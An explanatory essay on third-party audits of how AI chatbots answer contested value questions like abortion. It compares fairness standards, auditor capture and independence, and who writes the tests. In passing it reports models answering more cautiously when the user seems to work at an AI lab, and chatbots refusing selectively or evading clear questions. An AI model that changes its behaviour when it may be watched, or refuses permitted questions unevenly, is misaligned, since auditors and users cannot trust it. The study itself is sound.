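# Who Should Audit AI on Contested Value Questions, and How to Keep the Auditors Independent

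## What an audit of contested values is, and what can go wrong with it

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against stated expectations. In a third-party audit, an organisation outside the company that built the system (the developer) does the checking. Most audits look for errors, security holes or dangerous abilities. Some look at how a chatbot handles contested value questions, such as those about abortion or gun ownership. Informed people disagree on these questions because their values differ, so no fact would settle them.

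Any two examiners would mark a chatbot's answer to 17 times 23 the same way, because arithmetic has a ground truth, meaning an answer key that people accept regardless of who does the testing. Examiners have no such key when a user asks whether abortion should be legal. The chatbot might answer yes, answer no, lay out the arguments on each side or decline to give a view. A reader who thinks abortion is a woman's basic right and a reader who thinks it is the killing of a child may both object to the two-sided reply, since neither regards the matter as open. An examiner who gives full marks for a balanced summary has therefore made a decision that some citizens reject.

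### Facts, claims and value judgements

An auditor's expectations can come from ethical principles, standards bodies, regulations (the US government's rules on unbiased AI would be one example) and other social norms, according to Diakopoulos (2026) in *Auditing AI Behavior*. Diakopoulos adds that the choice among these sources also guides what the auditor measures. It helps to ask whether each expectation concerns a fact, a developer's claim or a value.

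Factual questions are the easiest to audit. If a chatbot misstates Texas abortion law, the auditor can look up the statute. The auditor can also check a developer's claims about its own system, provided they are precise. If the developer promises that its chatbot never volunteers an opinion on abortion, the auditor can send a thousand differently worded requests and count the opinions. Abortion is a moral subject, but whether the promise is true is a factual question. The auditor can't test a claim like "Our model is fair" until somebody decides what "fair" means. These checks don't settle the value judgements, such as whether a chatbot ought to keep its opinions to itself or how much room it owes to a view that few people hold.

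Most real political questions mix facts and values. "Does a higher minimum wage hurt workers?" is partly an empirical question about jobs and hours, and partly a question of whether better pay for many makes up for lost work for some. "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" involves evidence on wages, crime and taxes, as well as a view of what citizens owe to foreigners. An auditor will let falsehoods through if they treat every heated question as pure opinion, and will mark other people's values as mistakes if they treat every one as factual. Some factual questions have no agreed answer for now because the evidence is thin or experts read it differently, but better data could settle them.

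Checking each sentence for truth doesn't solve the problem either, because an answer can favor one side by leaving out facts. A chatbot could report that most people in a country support legal abortion and leave out that support drops for abortions late in pregnancy, or it could report the drop and leave out the majority support.

### The five parts of an evaluation suite

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. That remark is about AI testing in general. When values are contested, assessors also disagree about what they want to measure, and the disagreement can enter at any of the five parts of an evaluation suite (the complete test).

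Whoever designs the audit decides which issues count as contested, which of them to include (abortion and guns, for example, but not trade policy), and whether a prompt says "fetus" or "unborn child". They also choose the scoring rules that define a good answer. Rewarding equal space for both sides assumes that the sides deserve it equally, and rewarding a refusal to take sides assumes that silence is harmless. People or a judge model (an AI model that scores the answers of other AI models) then apply the rules. Two scorers applying the same rule can still disagree about whether a paragraph is respectful, and their own politics may contribute to the disagreement.

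The last two parts, the method of combining scores and the pass mark, can decide the verdict. Suppose scorers rate a chatbot's answers on ten topics from −1 (leans fully left) to +1 (leans fully right), and it gets −0.5 on five topics and +0.5 on the other five. If the auditor averages the scores, the result is 0, and the chatbot appears perfectly balanced. If the auditor averages the size of each lean and ignores its direction, the result is 0.5, and the chatbot appears to take sides on every topic. Choosing between these methods means deciding whether a slant to the left on abortion can make up for a slant to the right on guns. If the pass mark is 0.6, this chatbot passes under either method, but if it is 0.2, the chatbot passes only under the first. Where to set the pass mark depends on whether one would rather tolerate some slant or condemn some acceptable systems, and no measurement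 can determine which is worse.

### Legitimacy without an answer key

If nobody can prove such a verdict right, people need another reason to accept it. An audit is legitimate if even those who dislike its result have reason to accept it as fairly made. Political theorists commonly say that legitimacy depends on who took part, how fair the procedure was and how good the results are.

The scheme goes back to David Easton, who in 1965 described politics as a system with inputs (citizens' demands and support) and outputs (government decisions). Fritz Scharpf built on this in 1999, arguing that input legitimacy comes from participation in making the rules, and output legitimacy from rules that solve problems. This account largely left out the process between inputs and outputs. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, filled that gap with "throughput" legitimacy,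 which depends on whether the process is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation.

Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about the European Union, and an auditor doesn't govern anyone, so the comparison is loose. It is still useful because an auditor of contested values is in nearly the opposite position to the EU. Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely on its outputs because Europeans lacked the shared identity that would make participation count. A bridge inspector can point to bridges that stay up, but an auditor who reports that a chatbot leans left has no comparable evidence, since those who dispute the verdict usually dispute the standard behind it as well. Some results are observable, such as whether people in both camps come to trust the chatbot more, but the auditor's legitimacy has to rest mostly on participation and procedure. These can also conflict, as Schmidt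 warns of all three sources of legitimacy. For example, a panel of two hundred citizens broadens participation but may leave nobody clearly answerable for the verdict.

### How auditors lose their independence

Procedure is worth little if somebody has distorted it, and scholars of regulation have long studied how that happens. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think people diagnose it far too readily. They define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through that industry's intent and action. They add that other interests, such as labour unions or activists, can do the same.

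Auditors can be captured in two ways. Funder capture occurs when an auditor's choices or findings shift towards the interests of its funders, whether a developer, a foundation or a government department. Partisan capture occurs when they shift towards one political side because of the auditor's staff, its donors or a government, and progressive and conservative funders raise the same concern.

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. An accuser should offer an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the interested party acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused the move. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission in place because such a body would come to take "the business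 and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one interested man made a prediction, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

The standard is even harder to meet on contested values, because people also disagree about what the public interest is. The best available substitute is probably the procedure the auditor published beforehand. If the auditor drops twelve questions after seeing the scores, and the change helps the funder, people on every side can see that the auditor departed from the procedure.

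Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, which does not. By the same reasoning, a slightly slanted audit may still be worth having, but if it carries an official seal, it could mislead more people than having no audit would.

Their insistence on intent makes sense before anyone accuses a regulator, but it would miss much of what goes wrong with auditors, whose judgement can also be biased unintentionally. Some auditors do favour clients deliberately. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) recall that Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and that US regulators found its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had conspired to hide accurate figures. But Moore and colleagues believe most compromised professionals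 never notice what is happening to them, a process they call moral seduction. Pressures build up slowly, each concession seems justified when the auditor makes it, and worries about conflicts of interest look like outsiders' exaggerations.

One experiment provides some evidence of this unconscious drift. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five cases that accounting rules did not clearly resolve. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. This gap is modest, but it appeared even though the client was imaginary and no fee was at stake. The auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. In follow-up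 experiments, participants who were not auditors were paid for accurate private estimates, yet their estimates still leaned towards the side they had represented, so they apparently believed what they were saying. These findings are relevant to contested value questions because rules do not settle those either, and auditors must rely on judgement.

Auditors can be captured through a shared outlook even when they have no client. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that American bank regulators often sided with the banks before the crash of 2007–2008, when plausible arguments existed on both sides, partly because they had come to see the world as bankers did. According to a summary in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status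 and people they know socially. This may explain partisan capture better than money does. If every member of an audit team went to the same few universities, or to the same sort of church, one side's way of putting the abortion question may sound normal to them. Banning bribes and keeping the team at a distance from its funder won't help with that, so the team needs members who disagree with one another.

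Accountants also distinguish independence in fact, meaning that the auditor is actually free from influence, from independence in appearance, meaning that an informed outsider would conclude the auditor is. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the profession's international ethics code, calls for both and lists five threats: self-interest, self-review (checking one's own earlier work), advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission based its standard on appearance. An auditor fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial.

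In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues complain that the accounting profession has tended to fix the appearance of auditor independence without fixing the independence itself. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, makes the lead partner on an audit rotate every five years but lets the firm stay. Appearance matters more in an audit of contested values, because a bankruptcy may eventually expose a bad financial audit, but nothing similar exposes a slanted verdict on an AI's answers about abortion. The appearance of independence is also harder to achieve there, because there is no single reasonable observer. A conservative and a progressive can draw opposite conclusions from the same list of the auditor's donors, and the auditor has to satisfy both.

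### Who audits AI today

Outside auditing of AI expanded quickly in 2026. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, and named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditing methods have not kept up. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the science and the field's independence, and *Can independent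 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) notes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

Almost all of this work concerns safety. Buck, a LessWrong user who works at the research group Redwood, classified thirteen existing or proposed kinds of outside assessment. His list includes METR, Apollo, the British and American government institutes, and groups that grade companies' risk management. The assessments mostly cover dangerous capabilities, security and sabotage by the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a leading proposal, is also limited to safety and security, though it has an appendix on the auditee-pays model, in which the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. New York City came closer to a value question in 2021, when it required audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026)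 concludes that, on the evidence so far, that law is too narrow to have changed much in how employers behave.

Technical expertise is the main thing that does not carry over from safety audits to audits of contested values. A biosecurity specialist can judge better than most people whether a chatbot's instructions would help to make a pathogen, but nobody has comparable authority on whether abortion should be legal. The difference is one of degree, because safety audits also require a value judgement about how much risk to accept, but much of what they test has a factually correct answer.

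The safety field's rules on independence only partly meet the needs of an audit of contested values. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, that the leading developers neither own nor govern them nor do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. An auditor of political answers needs all of these protections, but the ties they rule out are commercial. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have already been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much AI safety work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds the same names recurring across the Forum's twelve member organisations. For example, a METR board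 member was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these connections don't prove capture, but they do show how a shared outlook could form. That would be a much bigger problem for an auditor of contested values than for a tester of biological risks.

Other practices from the safety field would work better on values than they do on safety. The Forum wants developers to bring in several evaluators and let them publish where they disagree, which suits a subject on which people normally disagree. Buck argues that generating facts and analysing evidence are different jobs, perhaps for different organisations. One body could collect a chatbot's answers on abortion, and others with different politics could judge them. An auditor of values can also usually publish the answers and let readers judge for themselves, whereas safety assessors often have to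 ask the public to trust conclusions that rest on a company's secrets.

Auditors also mostly don't need to work inside the company. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, calls the plan to seat evaluators among a developer's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about abortion, so inside access matters mainly for checking claims about training or internal instructions. An ordinary account may even produce more representative answers. Transluce found that leading models adapt their answers to who the user seems to be, and are somewhat more cautious when the user seems to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are a reason for auditors to ask questions the way ordinary users would.

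## Deciding what counts as a fair answer

An auditor who has collected a chatbot's answers to "Should abortion be legal?" needs a standard to judge them by, and the same answer can pass one standard and fail another. Auditors and researchers can choose from at least seven. They can require the chatbot to decline to take a side, present the main positions, treat mirror-image requests alike, win equal approval from opposed groups, match the spread of public opinion, follow expert consensus, or keep to its developer's published rules.

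### Why no standard is perfectly neutral

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible because the idea itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Taking a moderate position doesn't avoid the problem, since moderate views are political too, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can verify an answer's neutrality afterwards, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. The paper adds that people choose a chatbot's training data, and that a chatbot with no slant on average can still give a slanted reply.

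The point about verification is the weakest of these, because an auditor can compare answers with one another, or survey readers, without knowing anyone's intentions. The lack of a value-free starting point is harder to get around, and all seven standards have some value built into them.

Fisher and colleagues cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight techniques for approximating it. These apply to a single answer, to one system's behaviour across many users and questions, or to all the systems in use. They write M(x) for the system's answer to question x.

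| Level | Technique | Formal definition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal: give no response | M(x) = ∅ | Users get no help |
| Answer | Avoidance: say something related without answering | dist(M(x), y*) > k, where y* is the answer the user wanted | Can confuse or frustrate users |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism: present all reasonable views | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | Somebody must decide what is reasonable |
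| Answer | Output transparency: take a side and label the bias | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | A label doesn't remove the bias |
| System | Uniform neutrality: respond alike whoever asks | M(x) given user data K ≈ M(x) given user data L | Rules out personal advice |
| System | Reflective neutrality: mirror each user's bias | User Uⱼ gets system Mⱼ | Can entrench users' views |
| System | System transparency: publish the system's bias | Mᵢ comes with a description B(i) | Users may still be swayed |
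| All systems | Neutrality through diversity: offer systems with different biases | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | Users meet contradictory answers |

The researchers rate each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control. Some techniques would strike many people as odd kinds of neutrality. Under reflective neutrality, for example, a chatbot could tell one user that abortion is a basic right and another that it is killing. According to Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, researchers still need to find out which approximations of neutrality users value.

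### Declining to take a side

The simplest standard is that a chatbot should take no side, either by refusing the question or by giving information without a verdict. The argument for this is that a company's product shouldn't steer people's political choices. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists abortion rights among the subjects on which the company has trained its chatbot, Claude, to discuss different perspectives without offering its own opinions.

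Few people want a chatbot to stay neutral on every question. In 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each individual must decide, as Andrew Hall, who studies how Americans perceive bias in chatbots, recalls in *AI's Political Architecture*. Fisher and colleagues point out that outright refusal could also keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

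A chatbot can also decline selectively. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave AI models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two versions of Qwen3.5 rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. An auditor who counts refusals therefore has to count them separately for each side.

### Presenting the main positions

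Researchers call the next standard Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) splits it into two scores. If H is the set of positions that people actually hold and M is the set that the chatbot presents, then:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose the auditor counts four positions on abortion: legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most and illegal in all. A chatbot presents the two middle positions and a third that nobody holds. Its coverage is 2/4 and its validity is 2/3. The auditor needs both scores, because a chatbot could reach full coverage by listing every view imaginable.

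Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, thinks a neutral writer should present all the main views sympathetically, with their best arguments, and treat the moderate view as just one of them. John Stuart Mill likewise urged people to consider opposing views in their most persuasive form.

On settled facts, the same approach leads to false balance, giving a weak claim the same standing as a strong one. If a user asks whether abortion causes breast cancer, a paragraph for each side would mislead them, because large studies have found no link. The usual remedy is to separate facts from values and balance only the values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested answers about whether to tax carbon but left out the question of whether the climate is changing.

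People disagree about where to draw that line. Fisher and colleagues expected chatbots to give straight answers on statements drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they judged Claude too cautious for often offering several perspectives. Yet the Declaration gives everyone a right to life and to liberty, and both sides of the abortion debate could appeal to it. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) draws the line according to the user. A chatbot needn't hedge about the shape of the earth with most people. But Stray thinks it should give a flat-earther the best flat-earth arguments alongside the better ones for a round earth, an approach many scientists would call false balance.

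Even on pure questions of value, someone has to decide which positions count. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing positions by how many people hold them, regardless of how plausible they are. If an answer has room for k positions and the population is n, any like-minded group of at least n/k people is guaranteed representation. Stray thinks auditors may be able to handle only three to five groups. With five, the threshold is 20% of the population, so a group that makes up 19% has no guarantee of being represented.

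Auditors also shouldn't compile the list of positions from chatbots' own answers. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, mapped the views that models will express and found that most seemed unable to argue for the authoritarian left or the liberal right. An auditor who relied on those models would not notice that these positions were missing.

### Treating mirror-image requests alike

An auditor can compare two answers instead of judging one in isolation. For example, they can request one persuasive essay in favour of legal abortion and one against it, have scorers rate how helpful each is, and record the gap between the ratings. A smaller gap is better. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs, and a chatbot lost marks if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) adds a separate check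 on tone, using pairs such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. For countries with several parties, *Polistemics* (2026) measures the gap between the best- and worst-treated parties.

Testing a chatbot with paired requests is attractive because the auditor doesn't need a view on abortion, only on whether the two requests really are mirror images. Often they aren't. A chatbot that wrote equally convincing essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would get full marks, even though the claim is false. An auditor who pairs Obama with Reagan likewise assumes that the two presidents deserve equal warmth.

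The auditor also has to define "alike". Anthropic reports in its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* that when it had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. A definition can also be too strict. Anthropic notes that models would rarely pass if qualifying words such as "although" had to appear at the same point in both essays.

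### Matching the public or the experts

Some researchers ask a chatbot the same survey questions many times and compare its answers with the public's. If pᵢ is the share of the public that chooses option i and qᵢ is the share of the chatbot's answers that choose it, one simple measure of the distance between them is ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. In a country where 60% want abortion legal and 40% want it illegal, a chatbot that answers "legal" 90% of the time has a distance of 0.3 from the public.

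Hall would base a chatbot's default worldview on the views of the American people, rather than let governments or a few technology executives choose it. This has clear democratic appeal, but majorities can be wrong about justice. In the 1950s most white Americans disapproved of interracial marriage, and a chatbot that matched their views would have disapproved too. The auditor must also choose whose views to match, since Texas, the United States and the world would give different targets. Stray and colleagues object that nobody has shown why the existing spread of opinion should count as neutral.

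Under expert consensus, a chatbot should assert a claim when at least a set share of qualified people, perhaps 90%, accept it. This works well for the breast cancer question, and it is the best protection against false balance. It doesn't work for whether abortion should be legal, because no profession has special authority on that. If most moral philosophers favoured legal abortion, an auditor who failed every chatbot that presented the case against it would be enforcing the philosophers' politics. Hall warns against an "expert"-driven monoculture even on what counts as evidence.

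### Equal approval

Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the idea of equal approval in February 2025. The formal version, with a large study, followed in May 2026. The auditor divides people by their position on the issue and asks each group to rate an answer. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two groups' approval scores, from 0 to 1. The auditor first discards any answer that another answer beats with one group while doing at least as well with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The fair answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

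y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

For example, suppose supporters and opponents of legal abortion rate three answers. A one-sided answer scores 0.75 with supporters and 0.45 with opponents, a balanced one 0.66 and 0.64, and a refusal 0.40 and 0.40. The auditor discards the refusal, even though both groups score it equally, because both prefer the balanced answer. The auditor then chooses the balanced answer over the one-sided one because the gap between the groups' scores is smaller, at 0.02 rather than 0.30.

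Stray wrote that this procedure "defines an empirical ground truth". Anyone can repeat the surveys to check which of the tested answers comes closest to equal approval, but surveys can't show that neutrality means equal approval. Their results therefore identify a neutral answer only for people who already accept that definition. Stray and colleagues defend the definition with John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, and with the practical aim of keeping both sides on an information source they trust. Someone who regards abortion as murder may not care about either.

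The study shows that chatbots can come close to the standard. Its 7,434 American participants rated answers on twenty issues, and on every issue at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Of the eight kinds of answer tested, the most successful gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. It scored best on 60% of the issues, and its average gap was only 0.01.

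On abortion, one of the harder issues, conservatives' approval dropped by 26% when the answer was balanced instead of arguing their side. The researchers attributed this to dislike of seeing the other side included at all. The wording of the survey mattered too. Averaged over all issues, balance lowered ratings by up to 10% when participants said whether they approved of an answer, but by no more than 2% when they said whether it was fair.

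Hostile audiences are a problem for any standard based on approval. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them, a pattern called the hostile media effect. Stray accepts that approval may be low on the most bitter questions, perhaps 20% on each side for whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, and asks only that it be equal. That is a good reply if both sides are equally hostile. But if opponents of abortion distrust all chatbots, they will mark down even an answer that treats them well, and the auditor will have to prefer one that leans their way. A campaign group could exploit this by telling its members to disapprove of everything. The small average gap suggests that this wasn't a serious problem among participants recruited online for a study, but they had little reason to game the result, and people might have more in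 an audit that affected a large government contract.

The verdict also depends on who defines the groups. Stray and colleagues divide people issue by issue, which makes sense because views on labour unions and the death penalty barely follow the liberal-conservative divide. On abortion, they combined "legal in all cases" with "legal in most", and did the same on the other side, so someone who would ban abortion after twelve weeks could fall into either group. On guns, participants chose between stricter controls and broad Second Amendment rights, although a person may want some of both. Because the groups count equally whatever their size, any faction also has a strong incentive to be recognised as a side.

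Some critics of formal equality argue that treating a weaker group and a stronger one alike preserves the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives small groups more weight than their numbers alone would, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. They also respond to the objection that people can approve of an answer that isn't true, arguing that each side will punish misleading arguments from the other. They leave testing that claim to future research, and their study couldn't test it because it avoided purely factual questions.

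### Holding developers to their own rules

Many auditors would prefer not to choose among these standards, and they can instead check just whether the chatbot does what its developer promised. The score is the share of sampled answers that comply with the published rules. Hall favours a similar approach, in which outside bodies would verify companies' claims about their models but not dictate how each company resolves hard questions. Checking against published rules also makes complaints more precise. OpenAI publishes a long rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, with a set of test scenarios. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

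Such an audit can catch a company that breaks its word, but the company still chooses the values. A developer that openly promised a chatbot loyal to one political party would pass if it delivered one. OpenAI acknowledges that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves value judgements. It also says that when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it may change either the behaviour or the Spec. An auditor should therefore test against a dated copy of the rules and report any later changes. Otherwise, a developer could turn a failure into a pass by rewriting them.

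*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes what can happen when an audit begins after someone has chosen the objective. An American health care algorithm was meant to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted their future costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have approved it. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's authority.

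Some published rules are too vague to test on their own. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards "balanced information" on political questions, but an auditor would probably need one of the other six standards to check whether it does. Published rules may also cover less than the public assumes. Anthropic's rules apply on its own platforms, but businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values.

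### One question under all seven standards

Suppose a user asks "Should abortion be legal?" and the auditor considers three possible replies: a refusal, one paragraph for each side, and "Yes, in most cases" with reasons.

| Standard | Refusal | A paragraph for each side | "Yes, in most cases" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking no side | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Main positions | Fails, with no coverage | Full coverage of two positions, half of four | Low coverage |
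| Mirror-image requests | Passes if both camps get refusals | Passes if both camps get the same reply | Passes if both camps get the same reply |
| Equal approval | Probably fails, because both groups prefer balance | Probably the best of the three | Probably fails, because opponents disapprove |
| Public opinion | No position to compare | Matches an evenly divided public | Matches only if given as often as the public holds this view |
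| Expert consensus | Nothing to check | Can check only the facts | Can check only the facts |
| Developer's rules | Fails if the rules promise information | Passes if the rules promise balance | Passes if the rules promise frank opinions |

The sharpest conflict is over the plain "yes". A chatbot that gave this reply to everybody would be consistent, so it would pass the mirror-image comparison even though half the country might resent the answer. Public opinion and equal approval are different standards whenever the public doesn't divide evenly. With a 60–40 split, the public-opinion standard gives the larger camp more weight, while equal approval gives both camps the same weight.

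Increasing an answer's coverage can also lower its approval. Adding the view that abortion should be illegal in all cases would raise coverage, but it could reduce approval among people who find that view abhorrent. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

An auditor can avoid some of these conflicts by matching the standard to the request. Expert consensus suits the medical claims within an answer, and the mirror-image comparison suits requests for a one-sided essay. For the open question, coverage and equal approval are the strongest candidates. Coverage makes more sense if the auditor thinks a chatbot's main purpose is to inform people about views they might not have met, and equal approval if the auditor thinks it is to remain a source that both camps will use.

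## Choosing who writes the questions and scoring rules

Somebody has to choose between coverage and equal approval, pick the issues, and word the prompts. This could be the developer, a government, a panel of experts, a representative panel of the public, a group of political opponents working together, or several rival bodies that each write their own test suite.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, addresses a similar question about tests for dangerous capabilities and proposes choosing who writes them in two steps. The first step identifies who has the expertise, security clearances, model access and money to write the test. The second chooses among them based on speed, freedom from conflicts of interest, and whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work. This approach favours government institutes, which can use classified information,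 for testing whether a model gives detailed help with advanced bioweapons. For testing whether a model helps with hacking, it favours outside organisations with public funding, possibly alongside AI developers.

Almost anyone is able to write questions about contested values, because a question about abortion takes no security clearance or inside access. Question writers therefore have to be chosen mainly for their independence and for whether people on both sides would accept their right to set the standard, a criterion the Oxford-led group had little reason to consider.

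### The developer

Anthropic, for example, wrote its own test suite of paired requests. The company chose 150 political topics and nine kinds of task, from formal essays to humour. It also chose to measure whether the two answers in a pair were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side's arguments, and whether the chatbot refused. One of its own Claude models did the main grading. Anthropic released the prompts and results in November 2025. On even-handedness, its Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

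Developers know their systems well and can cheaply test every version before release. Anthropic published the prompts for its test, so critics can rerun it. The company also ranked itself behind two competitors, so it hasn't rigged the test in any crude way.

A developer trains its chatbot towards one idea of fairness and then tests for the same idea, so the score won't reflect the objections of someone who thinks a chatbot should give frank opinions, or that some causes don't deserve a persuasive essay. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* adds that the developer decides which failures matter, where to set the threshold and which results to disclose. Forum AI sells outside evaluations, so it profits if people believe this, but the argument is sound.

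### A government

The US government has tried to set a standard through its purchasing. President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
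- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In the order, Trump argues as a buyer. He accepts that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market, but says it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, quotes the order's leading example, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers. The complaint had some basis, since Google had paused Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024 over pictures like these. Governments also write specifications for the other things they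 buy, and voters can remove the officials responsible.

Critics reply that the order takes a side. Its definition of neutrality, which Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reproduces, gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its one example of a dogma. In a news report carried by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology noted that the order rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints, such as those on systemic racism and "transgenderism", but no right-leaning ones. Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology. The free-market think tank R Street raises concerns about government overreach in *Trump’s woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem*.

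This objection doesn't depend on disliking Trump's politics. Conservatives would have the same objection if a Democratic president promised neutral AI and named only Christian nationalism and climate denial as dogmas.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies, turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters and any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. It can also request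 the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB gives paired prompts on political topics as an example.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. OMB's memo told them to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It sets a standard but contains no questions, scoring rules or pass mark, which leaves vendors to test themselves.

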